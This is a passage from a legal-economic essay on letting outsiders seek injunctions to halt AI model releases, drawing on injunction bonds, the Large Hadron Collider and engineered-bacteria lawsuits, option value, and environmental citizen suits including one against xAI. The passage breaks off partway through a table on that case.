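A plaintiff who could collect damages without halting the developer has less to lose by waiting. This partly answers the worry that threats are cheaper under a stop right than under Rule 4 because the stopper pays only after losing. The chance of winning reduces the expected loss from waiting and the expected payment for halting by the same proportion. With a harm of 20, a price of 60 and an even chance of winning, the plaintiff would lose 10 on average by waiting and 30 by halting, so a threat to halt would not be believable.

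The bond has to cover the full cost, though. If the plaintiff can lose no more than a bond of *B*, they compare (1 − *P*)*h* with (1 − *P*)*B* and stop the activity whenever *h* is greater than *B*. With a bond of 5, someone who would suffer a harm of 6 could profitably halt an activity worth 20. Richard Brooks's proof avoids this problem by assuming that both sides can pay and the court can measure cost and harm accurately. He accepts that a judge who thinks the plaintiff could not pay should count that against granting the order.

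### Harm for which nobody will pay

The proof also depends on the plaintiff being able to collect damages from the defendant. If the harm is death, or if it would bankrupt the defendant, the plaintiff loses the whole of *h* without an order, even after winning the case. The plaintiff will then stop the activity whenever

*h* > (1 − *P*)*c*.

The chance of winning no longer cancels out, so plaintiffs will halt activities too often. Suppose stopping an activity would cost 60, letting it continue would do the plaintiff 40 in harm, and the plaintiff has an even chance of winning. The plaintiff would pay 30 on average to avoid a harm of 40, and so will halt the activity even though the halt costs more than the harm it prevents. Overconfidence now matters too. A plaintiff who felt 90 percent sure of winning would expect to pay only 6, and would halt the same activity to avoid any harm greater than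 that.

This is a serious limitation for a stop right over AI, because the main reason for having one is to prevent harm that money cannot repair. Letting the plaintiff decide works best where both sides can pay and an ordinary claim for damages already offers some protection.

With a dangerous model, however, the outsider may well halt too little, because most of the harm would fall on other people. If the outsider bears only a share *s* of the harm, it stops the activity when *sh* > (1 − *P*)*c*. The two errors cancel only if *s* equals 1 − *P*. For a laboratory that would bear one percent of the harm, that requires a 99 percent chance of winning. At any lower chance, the laboratory would sometimes not seek a halt that was worth making.

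### Should the strength of the case matter?

John Leubsdorf, whose 1978 article supplied the idea behind Posner's formula, rejected the proposal. In *Preliminary Injunctions*, Leubsdorf (2007) argued that courts should keep considering the strength of the plaintiff's claim and the irreparable injury that a wrong decision either way would do to the parties' rights. In his view, only harm to legally protected rights counts, so a plaintiff with almost no case has little such harm to prevent, however harmful the activity is.

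How much the two sides disagree depends on how much of the defendant's loss the bond covers. If it covered the whole loss, a plaintiff with irreparable harm and a small chance of winning could also get the order under Posner's formula. But Grosskopf and Medina report that the plaintiff often pays only a fraction of the defendant's loss. While that remains true, Leubsdorf has the better argument, since a judge who ignored the strength of the case would leave defendants with uncompensated losses from many weak claims.

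Eric Brooks, in *Rethinking Preliminary Remedies* (2023), thinks both approaches are wrong. He imagines two people fighting over a farm. One says she inherited it from her uncle, and the other says he bought it before the uncle died. If the court lets whoever values the farm more keep it until the trial, she may get it for two years because of her sentimental attachment. Property law ignores that attachment, so it would have no bearing on the final judgment.

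He also objects to multiplying the chance of winning by the size of the harm. He argues that legislators already weighed the harms against each other when they wrote the law, so a judge who weighs them again counts them twice. He compares the formula to diagnosing obesity by multiplying a patient's body-mass index by their waist measurement. Each measure is a reasonable test, but the product has no clear meaning.

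Eric Brooks's model is a January 2022 Supreme Court ruling that blocked a federal rule requiring employees to be vaccinated or tested for Covid-19. The government expected the rule to save more than 6,500 lives, and the states and employers challenging it expected billions of dollars in unrecoverable costs. After finding that the agency had exceeded its powers, the court declined to weigh the lives against the costs because it said elected officials should make such choices. Brooks thinks judges should also decline to weigh such harms when they are less sure of the law.

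He makes one allowance for the fact that the judge will look at the case again. Other things being equal, the judge should prefer the order that is easier to reverse, because it leaves more choices open later. He calls this option value.

Bray also focuses on irreversibility, but he wants judges to give less weight to the strength of the case, since they are likely to misjudge it so early. In his view, a preliminary injunction is chiefly useful for stopping a party from making the final judgment useless before it is issued, such as by demolishing a disputed house or exporting a disputed Vermeer. If a defendant reveals a trade secret during the lawsuit, no later order can make it secret again.

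Publishing a model's weights is similarly irreversible. Bray adds that a judge can grant an order for a day, a week or a month and reconsider it as evidence comes in. A three-week halt while a second laboratory repeated the pathogen test would fit this description, because the judge would be waiting for a specific result by a set date.

But the laboratory would still need a legal claim. A preliminary injunction protects rights the plaintiff may turn out to have, and if no law forbids releasing a dangerous model, *P* is zero regardless of the test result. Even Brooks and Schwartz require some claim. A statute that creates a stop right would have to supply one by defining how dangerous a model must be before an outsider may object to its release.

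Bray, in *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction* (2025), argues that federal judges increasingly decide preliminary injunction motions on the strength of the case alone, and he criticises the change. If he is right about this trend, it will hurt plaintiffs who have good evidence of danger but rely on an untested legal argument. Such plaintiffs may be common in disputes over a new technology.

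### The refinery on St Croix

Few residents or nonprofits could post a bond large enough to cover a big company's losses. Federal judges have sometimes dealt with this by setting small bonds, as in the Limetree Bay case. It involved an oil refinery on St Croix, in the US Virgin Islands, that reopened in early 2021 after being closed for about a decade. Within days it sprayed an oily mist over nearby homes, and it did so again in May. Oil got into the cisterns where many residents collect rainwater for drinking. The Environmental Protection Agency then ordered the refinery to stop, and it has not resumed production.

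Residents still lacked clean water. For about a year the companies supplied bottled water under a mediation and bankruptcy plan. When that ended, residents asked for a preliminary injunction to make the companies continue. The judge granted it only for people who could not buy water without giving up other necessities, and then had to decide on the bond.

In *Boynes v. Limetree Bay Ventures, LLC* (District Court of the Virgin Islands, 2023), the residents asked for no bond, or one of $250. As a fallback, they offered $50,000, plus $50 for each household if many more than 1,000 joined. Limetree Bay Terminals, which would have to supply the water, wanted a bond equal to the programme's full cost for a year, with more to follow each year it ran.

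Terminals knew the residents could never raise that much and proposed instead that each household pay for a test of its cistern. A household whose water showed no contamination would forfeit the money and leave the programme. The judge praised the idea but turned it down. The cost of testing would have ended the programme for people this poor, and arguments over the method could have gone on endlessly. Families who failed to qualify might also have concluded their water was safe to drink, when the test had only ruled out oil from the refinery.

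The judge set the bond at $50,000, plus $50 for every household above 1,000. The residents had two weeks to post it or withdraw, and they posted it.

Terminals appealed, and in August 2024 the Third Circuit upheld both the order and the bond. The court explained that an injunction bond provides a fund to compensate a wrongly restrained defendant and makes plaintiffs "think carefully" before accepting the order. A bond should normally be large enough to do both. But when the plaintiffs are much poorer than the defendant, they may be unable to pay for a bond that would fully compensate it. The judge may then set a smaller bond, after specifically finding that the plaintiffs cannot post the full amount and weighing the hardship to each side.

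A bond of $50 per household may have been too small to compensate Terminals for a wrongful order. In arguing over who should qualify, the residents' lawyers put the annual cost of water at $11,680, apparently for one household. If supplying it cost Terminals even a tenth of that, the bond would cover about 4 percent of the first year's bill, and Terminals would have no way to recover the rest even if it won the lawsuit. The bond also probably did little to make the residents think carefully, since they had offered that sum themselves.

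*Preliminary Injunctions and Environmental Litigation* defends the ruling by arguing that the four-factor test already protects defendants. A judge grants an order only after finding that the plaintiff is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm, so wrongful orders should be uncommon. This fairly answers the complaint that small bonds invite frivolous halts, but it doesn't help the occasional defendant who eventually wins. Relying on the test to protect defendants also makes it more important that judges apply it carefully. If a bond covers 4 percent of the defendant's loss, the judge should count the other 96 percent in the balance of hardships. The Third Circuit did consider that loss, and found it slight compared with the danger of people drinking water contaminated with oil.

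The ruling would be of limited help to an outsider who wanted to halt an AI developer. The government had already shut the refinery, so the residents' bond did not have to cover the cost of stopping a business. In a 2010 case, the Third Circuit said it had never excused the bond for an order that stopped commercial, money-making activity, and the Limetree judge noted that the water programme did not stop any. An order halting the release of a commercial model would stop such activity, so a court would have less reason to excuse the bond. A poor plaintiff could still ask for a reduced bond under the 2024 ruling, but a well-funded nonprofit might struggle to show that it could not pay the full amount.

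Dobbs mentioned the possibility of the state guaranteeing bonds for plaintiffs who could not get them commercially. The company would then have a fund to claim against, and the outsider would not need to be rich. But an outsider with none of its own money at stake would have less reason to be careful, so a judge would have to examine its evidence more closely.

The White House has pushed for larger bonds in suits against the government. In March 2025 a presidential memorandum told federal agencies to ask for security under Rule 65(c) when someone sought an injunction against them. The judge still sets the amount, and Bray wrote in 2026 that courts often disregard the security requirement. Most people who sue could not come close to affording a bond that covered the cost of halting a large federal programme.

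### Taking the stopper's profit

A rich rival presents the opposite problem, because it can post any bond and may profit from the halt. Grosskopf and Medina consider a firm that gets an order against a competing product by claiming patent infringement, faces less competition while the order is in force, and then loses at trial. American courts will make the firm return money or property it received under the order, but they reject most claims to the profits it made because of the order.

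Grosskopf and Medina would make the firm hand over everything it gained at the defendant's expense, a remedy called disgorgement. But they doubt that it should always compensate the defendant's full loss. Society benefits when people with genuine grievances go to court, and the fear of an enormous bill could deter them. Disgorgement removes the profit motive for seeking a halt without making an honest applicant poorer. *Irreparable Benefits* (Lichtman 2007) makes a related criticism, that the usual test counts the harm a wrong decision does to one side but overlooks the benefit it gives the other.

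Suppose a rival calls a three-week halt that it knows is baseless, costing an AI company $10 million and earning itself $15 million. If the rival has to compensate the company, it still makes $5 million. Disgorgement would take the whole $15 million. A nonprofit that called the same halt and gained nothing would owe nothing. The court would have to estimate how much of the rival's income came from the delay, but it would not have to work out anyone's motives, as a bad-faith test would require.

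Disgorgement alone still gives the rival a reason to seek a halt, because the rival can gain from it but cannot lose. If there is a one in ten chance that the court will uphold the halt, the rival keeps $15 million in that case and otherwise ends up where it started, for an average gain of $1.5 million. If it only had to compensate the company, it would gain $6 million on average. If it had to give up its gain and also pay the company's $10 million loss, it would lose $7.5 million on average.

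The nonprofit's mistake leaves the company $10 million worse off, and nobody has to compensate it. Disgorgement therefore works better as an extra charge on rivals than as a replacement for the bond.

Making a rival give up its profit from a halt might also capture a loss that a bond would miss. Dobbs listed whether third parties can claim on a bond at all as an unsettled question. When a halt delays the release of free weights, most of the loss falls on users. Some of them will pay for the rival's model while they wait, and that money would be part of the profit the rival had to give up.

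## The Large Hadron Collider suits: asking a court to stop a possible catastrophe

A plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction needs a legal claim, and someone who fears a catastrophe may not have one. In March 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, which the European laboratory CERN had built near Geneva and was preparing to switch on. The machine collides beams of subatomic particles inside a ring 27 kilometres long. Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* describes the plaintiffs as Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer.

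*Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2008) lists the three disasters the plaintiffs feared. The collisions might create a tiny black hole that swallowed the Earth, a "strangelet" that converted the planet into exotic matter like itself, or a magnetic monopole that set off a runaway reaction. CERN's own safety panel had found no basis for concern.

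The plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of any major action before they take it. American agencies had helped pay for the collider, so the plaintiffs argued that those agencies had to complete such a study before anyone ran the machine. They also asked for a permanent injunction against CERN, which had not defended the suit. The Swiss embassy wrote that CERN disputed the court's jurisdiction because of how it had received the complaint.

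Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case that September, ruling that the collider was not a "major Federal action", so the statute did not apply and she had no power to hear the case. The test was how much the United States had paid and how much control it had. It had contributed $531 million, about 9 percent of the construction cost, and an earlier court had found 10 percent too little. It could attend meetings of CERN's council but not vote. Gillmor accepted that scientists disagreed and that the debate concerned more people than physicists, but said the debate belonged in politics.

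A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2010 on different grounds. In a short ruling, reprinted in Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), it held that Wagner lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue, because he had shown only a speculative fear and not a "credible threat of harm". The court added that even if the fear was sound, the lack of an American environmental study would not be the cause of the Earth's destruction, and no court order would bind CERN.

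Plaintiffs in Europe did no better, according to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), a law professor's study of the dispute. A Swiss court dismissed one suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity. The European Court of Human Rights refused to issue an emergency order, in a brief email that gave no reasons. By late 2009, no court had ruled on whether the collider was safe. It had been shut down for more than a year by then, but only because a faulty electrical connection had damaged it during testing.

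### A release that a court did stop

In the 1980s an outside group used the same American statute to stop scientists from releasing engineered bacteria. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, two scientists at Berkeley, wanted to spread the bacteria on a plot of potatoes, tomatoes and beans. Ordinary bacteria of that type help frost form on leaves. The scientists hoped the altered ones, which would not do this, would displace the natural ones and lengthen the growing season.

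The university took research money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US medical research agency, so it needed NIH's approval. NIH's advisers first backed the plan 7 to 5, with two abstentions. The scientists then cut the number of sites from six to one, and the advisers approved it 19 to 0. It would have been the first NIH-approved experiment to release engineered organisms into the open.

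The Foundation on Economic Trends sued in September 1983 with two other groups and two individuals. In May 1984, about a week before the experiment was due to start, a federal judge halted it and barred NIH from approving any others. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit kept the halt on the one experiment but lifted the wider ban.

NIH had lost because its review of the Berkeley plan was incomplete. In 1976 it had published an environmental study warning that engineered organisms might spread, find a niche and multiply, and that ending the experiments would not then stop them. But its review addressed spread in only one sentence, taken almost word for word from the scientists' proposal. NIH wrote that few living cells would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival. Nobody had considered what those few cells might do. The court ordered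 NIH to consider this before the experiment went ahead, but did not find that the bacteria were dangerous.

The foundation succeeded partly because the university could not legally act without NIH's approval, and the court could give NIH orders. No American agency could have stopped CERN. The judges in *Heckler* also didn't need to know how bacteria behave in a potato field, because they could compare NIH's earlier warning with its later review and see what the review had left out. If the Hawaii suit had gone further, the plaintiffs would have had to show that a safety report dealing directly with black holes was wrong.

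The D.C. Circuit also counted the inadequate review itself as irreparable injury, so the foundation did not have to prove that the bacteria would damage anything. Not all courts have agreed. A brief from the U.S. Department of Justice acknowledged that *Heckler* and two decisions of another appeals court did not limit irreparable injury to environmental harm. *Winter* now requires irreparable harm to be likely, so a similar suit would probably be harder to win today.

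George MacKinnon, one of the three appeal judges, agreed with the result reluctantly. NIH had publicly invited comments on the experiment, and the foundation had sent none. MacKinnon thought an early objection would probably have been answered and might have avoided the lawsuit. He also warned that opponents of new science were using environmental laws to delay it. The court did not discuss a bond in its opinion, and the ruling gave the university no compensation for its lost time. In March 1986 another court upheld an Environmental Protection Agency permit for testing altered bacteria, according to *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986), a case summary by the law reporter ELR.

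### Science that a judge cannot check

Johnson thinks a court should have decided whether the collider was safe enough to run. Courts seldom order people to stop being careless before anyone is hurt, so he first had to find a legal claim that did not depend on an environmental study. His closest precedent is a 1946 case about a Kentucky mine, where the company was removing pillars of coal from under a mountainside above a railway. The trial judge found that the ground would probably slip but refused an injunction, because people would die only if it slid as a train was passing. The appeals court reversed the decision, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

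A judge can understand the danger of a landslide more easily than the physics of a collider. The main evidence for the collider's safety was a paper by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, and John Ellis of CERN seemed to doubt that even well-educated physicists from other fields could follow it. A judge might have had ten days to prepare for a hearing. Johnson spent far longer on the science and still felt unable to say who was right.

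Courts usually turn to experts in this position, but here every expert had a stake. The collider's defenders might fear that opposing it would hurt their careers, while its critics feared that it would kill them. Everyone who wrote the two main papers on black-hole safety had ties to CERN. Johnson adds that it would cause a scandal if a drug company relied on a safety panel of its own employees.

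The usual tests for scientific testimony did not help either. One is whether a theory can be tested, but the only experiment that could prove the critics right would cause the catastrophe the suits sought to prevent. Another is whether scientists in the field generally accept the theory, but the plaintiffs were challenging those scientists' judgment.

Johnson proposes that judges examine how the scientists reached their conclusion. A judge can ask how new the underlying theory is, how many assumptions the argument needs, whether anyone independent has checked it, and whether a scientist who doubted it could say so without losing their job. The court's power to demand documents and question witnesses would help answer all of these questions.

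Johnson found several reasons for unease. In 1999 physicists argued that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later theorists showed that the collider could, if space has extra dimensions. Physicists then argued that any such black holes would evaporate, until a respected specialist questioned that too. The 2008 safety argument relied partly on observations of eight white dwarf stars. Johnson still thought disaster was very unlikely, and he took no position on whether to stop the machine.

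His method gives judges something they can assess. But while a run of abandoned safety arguments is a good reason to trust the latest one less, it provides very little evidence about whether black holes would destroy the planet.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The gap between those two things shows up in a formula that Johnson takes from three Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the experts' safety argument is sound. Then

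*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*).

Experts who call a risk one in a billion are giving only the chance of disaster if their argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that a flaw would raise the chance of disaster to one in 1,000. The total risk is then about one in ten million, a hundred times the experts' figure. That flaw rate is plausible, since journals retract at least 6.3 of every 100,000 papers in one large medical database, and many bad papers are never retracted.

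But almost all of that total comes from the one in 1,000 figure, which is invented. If the chance of disaster were still one in a billion after the argument failed, the flaw would not change the risk. An objector therefore needs some reason to think the disaster plausible, beyond the fact that experts make mistakes.

If the end of humanity counts as an infinite loss, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it makes the expected loss infinite, and only a chance of exactly zero brings the expected loss to zero. Giddings and Mangano wrote that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which Johnson points out could mean either a chance of zero or a chance of one in a trillion.

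Richard Posner, the judge behind the injunction formula, tried to avoid infinity by putting a price on extinction. He was assessing an older collider on Long Island, and assumed a one in a million chance of disaster over ten years. Johnson reran the sum with figures he thought just as defensible:

| | Benefits minus running and building costs | Loss from extinction | Average loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
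| **Posner** | $0.4 billion | $500 trillion | $0.5 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| **Johnson's alternative** | $1.3 billion | $180 trillion | $0.18 billion | +$1.1 billion |

Posner had valued a life at $50,000, while Johnson used $35,000. Posner also said he had plucked the yearly benefit "out of the air". Johnson then tried counting everyone who might live before the Sun destroys the Earth, which raised the loss to nearly $4 septillion (a 4 followed by 24 zeros). At Posner's odds, the average loss would be almost $4 quintillion, so high that no experiment could be worth running.

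The main reason to distrust such calculations is that they would justify halting almost anything. Someone could allege a one in a trillion chance that a new crop or vaccine will end the human race, and its benefits could never outweigh that chance. Johnson accepts this objection. He says that distrusting the physicists merely because scientists have been wrong before "proves too much", and that frivolous objectors could then manipulate judges.

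The arithmetic can also be used to argue against a halt. Stephen Hawking said that humanity needed the collider to avoid stagnating and eventually dying out. If there is a one in a trillion chance that he was right, stopping the collider also has an infinite average loss, so the calculation favours neither side. "Better safe than sorry", the catchphrase Sunstein (2003) uses for strong forms of precaution, does not help when either choice might be fatal.

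None of this rules out halts over small risks that are supported by evidence. In the Kentucky case, the ground would probably slip, and a railway ran below it. The only matter of chance was whether a train would be passing at the time, and a judge could roughly estimate that.

### What a delay can teach

A better argument for some halts does not depend on an infinite loss. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a choice cannot be undone and better information is coming, waiting has a value of its own, even for someone who does not mind taking risks. Eric Brooks wants judges to consider this value, known as option value.

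Suppose a release is worth 50 but has a 1 percent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 1,000. Releasing it now is worth 50 − 10 = 40 on average, which is better than never releasing it. Suppose also that a delay would reduce the value by 5, whether or not the release then goes ahead, but would reveal for certain whether the release causes the loss. The release would go ahead 99 times in 100, so waiting is worth 49.5 − 5 = 44.5 on average. Waiting is better, even though the release would probably have been harmless.

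The result depends on how likely the delay is to give an answer:

| Chance that the delay reveals the loss | Average value of waiting | Average value of releasing now |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44.5 | 40 |
| 50% | 39.75 | 40 |
| 0% | 35 | 40 |

The delay is worthwhile only if it has at least a 53 percent chance of settling the question. Whether the release can be reversed matters just as much. If people could withdraw it once trouble appeared, limiting the loss to 100, releasing now would be worth 49 and there would be no reason to wait.

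Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, applies this idea to the law and describes it as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while information comes in. Sunstein (2008) had earlier warned, in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, that the word "irreversible" can be stretched too far, because every loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs only forwards. If a drilling project starts five years late, nobody gets the oil during those five years. The 5 in the example stands for losses like that, and it grows if the halt drags on.

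Bray would have judges weigh the same three things before preserving the status quo: the harm from acting, the harm from not acting, and the prospect of learning more. The two lawsuits differ sharply on the third. NIH could study how far the bacteria might spread and what they would do. It is harder to say what a pause at CERN would have revealed. An independent panel could have checked the safety argument, but it would have used the same physics, and further theoretical work might have taken decades. Even running the collider for a while without apparent harm would not have proved it safe, since some of the feared black holes would have grown slowly and unnoticed.

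### What an outsider should have to show

*Heckler* suggests a workable standard for a stop right, between requiring that catastrophe be likely and requiring only that it be possible. The outsider should identify a particular way in which the harm could happen, support it with something better than their own fear, and point to a question about it that the developer has not properly answered. Requiring a likely catastrophe would exclude the dangers that justify having a stop right. In the example above, the delay was worthwhile at a 1 percent chance of harm. But if any possible catastrophe were enough, anyone who could imagine one could obtain a halt.

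Objectors should also name the test or review that would answer the question and say how long it would take. The laboratory that objected to the Monday release could do all of this, because a second laboratory could repeat its pathogen test in three weeks. Someone who objects only that more capable models might be dangerous in unforeseen ways could not, and should have to take the argument to a legislature, as Gillmor suggested. MacKinnon's complaint also supports requiring outsiders who have a fair chance to object earlier to do so or explain why they didn't.

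A developer might satisfy this standard with a long report that lists every danger without examining any. A judge can use Johnson's questions to test such a report. If only the company's own staff have checked it, or it depends on a method that is a few months old, the judge has grounds to order a short halt on fairly modest outside evidence.

The standard would still miss dangers that outsiders cannot see. Johnson describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers had left most of its lithium out of their model because they did not expect that type of lithium to contribute to the explosion. It did, and the bomb exploded with the force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted five. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the closed area and killed one of the crew. An independent physicist with the calculations might have questioned the omission. Without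 them, an outsider could have said only that experts are sometimes wrong, which should not be enough to stop anything. It is fair to ask outsiders for specific evidence only if they have had access to the developer's safety analysis.

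## Citizen suits: private enforcement of environmental law

The plaintiffs in the collider and bacteria cases had to argue about missing environmental studies because no statute let them sue over the danger itself. Many American environmental laws, by contrast, let private people sue a polluter for breaking the law, much as a government agency could. These cases are called citizen suits. Congress first authorized them in the Clean Air Act of 1970 and added a similar provision to the Clean Water Act two years later. Nearly every major federal environmental statute now has one, according to *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

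### What plaintiffs must do, and what they risk

Under the Clean Air Act, any person may sue a company that is breaking an emission limit or building a major source of pollution without the right permit. The plaintiff must usually first notify the company, the state and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), then wait sixty days, during which the company can comply or the government can take over. If the state or the EPA is already diligently pursuing the same violation in court, the private suit cannot go ahead, although the plaintiff may join a case in federal court. The Supreme Court said in *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987) that citizen suits should supplement government enforcement rather than replace it.

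A sixty-day notice period suits a case against a factory that pollutes every day. But if a laboratory found a danger on Friday in a model due for release on Monday, people would download the weights long before the laboratory could sue.

If the plaintiff wins, the judge can order the company to comply and fine it for each day of violation. The fine goes to the US Treasury, so the plaintiff does not profit from it, but the judge can also make the company pay for the plaintiff's lawyers and expert witnesses.

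A company that defeats a citizen suit normally gets no compensation. Judges award it legal fees only if the suit was frivolous or unreasonable, and neither statute compensates it for lost business. If a preliminary injunction stopped it during the case, it can claim against the plaintiff's bond, but judges often require only a token bond from public-interest plaintiffs.

Suppose a suit costs a residents' group $300,000 and has an even chance of success. If the company pays the group's costs when the group wins, the group loses $150,000 on average, whether the order would cost the company $1 million or $1 billion. Without a full bond, the group therefore has no financial reason to consider the company's loss.

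The usual justification, from Eric Brooks, is that legislators have already weighed the harms, so a factory has no right to the extra income it earns by exceeding the legal limit. This is a good answer once a court has found a violation, but a weaker one for a preliminary injunction, which may stop a factory that turns out to have obeyed the law.

Plaintiffs also need standing. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled that conservationists who feared that American-funded projects abroad would harm endangered animals lacked standing. Two members had visited the countries concerned and hoped to return, but the Court found this insufficient because they had no definite plans. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Court let plaintiffs sue over a South Carolina waste plant that had broken its mercury limit 489 times. The trial judge had found no proven damage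 to the river, but the plaintiffs had standing because reasonable fear of the pollution had kept their members from using it. People who live beside a factory can often establish standing in this way. Someone who fears that an AI model could harm anybody on Earth may well be unable to, as Wagner was in the collider case.

### The dam and the snail darter

The most famous citizen suit stopped a dam that was about four-fifths finished. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. In 1973 David Etnier, a zoologist, found an unfamiliar three-inch fish there and named it the snail darter. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act a few months later, and the government listed the fish as endangered in 1975. The act forbids federal agencies to destroy the habitat that an endangered species depends on.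 Hiram Hill, a law student, and several others sued TVA in 1976.

The trial judge accepted that the reservoir would probably wipe out the fish, but refused to stop the dam because doing so would waste about $53 million of public money. An appeals court ordered the halt in January 1977, and the Supreme Court upheld that order 6–3 in *TVA v. Hill* (1978). Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to save species "whatever the cost", so judges could not weigh the fish against the money.

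Congress responded that year by creating a committee of senior officials that could exempt a project from the act. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. Charles Schultze, the president's chief economic adviser, pointed out that even with the dam about 95 percent complete, its benefits would not cover the cost of finishing it. The dam's supporters then put an exemption into a spending bill, which President Carter signed in September 1979. TVA closed the gates two months later.

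Hill and his fellow plaintiffs owed TVA nothing for a halt of more than two and a half years. If they had needed $53 million to stop the dam, they could not have stopped it, and the committee would never have examined whether it was worth finishing. That amount would also have been wrong, because TVA had already spent the money and could not recover it by completing the dam, and if Schultze was right, stopping cost the public nothing.

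Biologists found the snail darter in other rivers during the 1980s, and the government took it off the endangered list in 2022. In 2025 Thomas Near, a biologist at Yale, and several colleagues argued from genetic and physical evidence that it had never been a separate species. If halts were judged purely by hindsight, this one might count as wrongful nearly fifty years later, even though the plaintiffs had relied on the government's own list. That is a good reason to judge a halt by the evidence available at the time.

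### Who sues, and how often they win

The best counts of lawsuits cover a closely related type of case, in which the plaintiff claims that an agency did a poor job of reviewing a project's environmental effects. These are not strictly citizen suits, because the National Environmental Policy Act has no citizen-suit provision. Plaintiffs rely on general administrative law instead, as the group that stopped the Berkeley bacteria did. But many of the same organisations bring both kinds of suit, and they seldom have to pay for the delay if they lose.

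Chiappa and colleagues at the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, examined 387 such cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Their *Understanding NEPA Litigation* (2024) found that agencies won about 80 percent of the cases. On average, 4.2 years passed between the publication of the review or permit and the end of the appeal. Nonprofits brought 72 percent of the challenges, and ten organisations accounted for 35 percent of those.

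These figures probably make the suits look worse than they are. Appeals are the slowest disputes and the hardest to settle, and a case that the agency wins wasn't necessarily frivolous. Not every project stood still for 4.2 years, because a suit stops a project only if a judge orders a halt. The 80 percent figure is still a reason to be wary of automatic stays. If every suit had stopped its project on filing, about four halts in five would have been wrongful on the strictest test. Plaintiffs who had to pay for such halts would presumably have chosen their cases more carefully.

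Lawsuits under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) are rare overall but much more common for large infrastructure projects. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) reviewed 1,499 federal court opinions from 2001 to 2013 and estimated that opponents challenged only about one in 450 decisions under the act. *NEPA Litigation over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) examined 355 large projects that completed a full environmental study between 2010 and 2018 and found that 28 percent faced lawsuits, including almost two-thirds of the solar projects.

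The two results are compatible because most decisions under the act concern small matters that nobody challenges. The release of a leading AI model is more like a pipeline than a routine permit, because such releases are rare and widely publicised, and organised opponents already exist. The higher figure is therefore the better guide to how often outsiders might try to stop a release.

The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) has a worse reputation for abuse. *In the Name of the Environment* (Hernandez, Friedman and DeHerrera, 2015) examined suits filed under it from 2010 to 2012. Individuals and local associations, most with no record of environmental campaigning, brought 64 percent of them. About 80 percent of the suits over construction concerned "infill", meaning building in already developed areas. The study concluded that opponents often used the law to keep new neighbours out.

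Its three authors worked at Holland & Knight, a law firm that represents developers. The 80 percent figure also means little without knowing what share of California's construction is infill. *CEQA in the 21st Century* (BAE Urban Economics, 2016), a response written for an environmental foundation, calculated that fewer than one in a hundred projects that went through review led to a lawsuit. But that figure leaves out projects that developers shrank or abandoned because they expected a suit.

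Businesses use the law too. When the city of Manhattan Beach banned plastic shopping bags, a coalition of bag makers and distributors sued, arguing that the city should first have studied the environmental harm from paper bags. In 2011 California's supreme court held that the coalition was entitled to sue but ruled in the city's favor. An AI developer could use a broad stop right against a competitor in much the same way.

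In 2025 both systems became harder to use. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. A lower court had ruled that the environmental study did not adequately cover the extra drilling and refining the line would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in May and told judges to defer substantially to agencies about how much to study. It added that a flaw in a study is not by itself enough to block a project. Judges halted a project over an inadequate review in *Heckler*, but they may now be less willing to do so.

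A month later California exempted most infill housing from review, along with day-care centres, rural clinics and some advanced factories. Neither reform made losing plaintiffs pay for the delay they caused. As with the Tellico Dam, the authorities responded to unwelcome halts by narrowing the grounds for them, which also shuts out plaintiffs with good cases.

### xAI's gas turbines

In 2026 a civil-rights organisation used the Clean Air Act against xAI, an AI developer founded by Elon Musk and now part of SpaceX. xAI runs its chatbot Grok from large data centres around Memphis, Tennessee. A subsidiary installed gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to power the second data centre, Colossus 2, about a mile away.

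xAI told the state's environmental regulator about its plans in July 2025. Four days later the regulator replied, in a two-paragraph letter, that the turbines needed no permit because each would sit on a trailer and stay for less than a year. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) objects that one of the models is almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds. It estimates that 27 turbines could emit about 1,730 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which help form smog, while the next-largest industrial source in the Memphis area emitted 743. Several NAACP members live nearby. One has stopped sitting in his garage with the door open, and another, a nurse, moved away. Under *Laidlaw*, changes like these can support standing.

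The number of turbines grew while the case advanced:

| 2026 | Step in the dispute | Turbines |
|---|---|---|
| **13 February** | The NAACP gives notice that it will sue | 27 |
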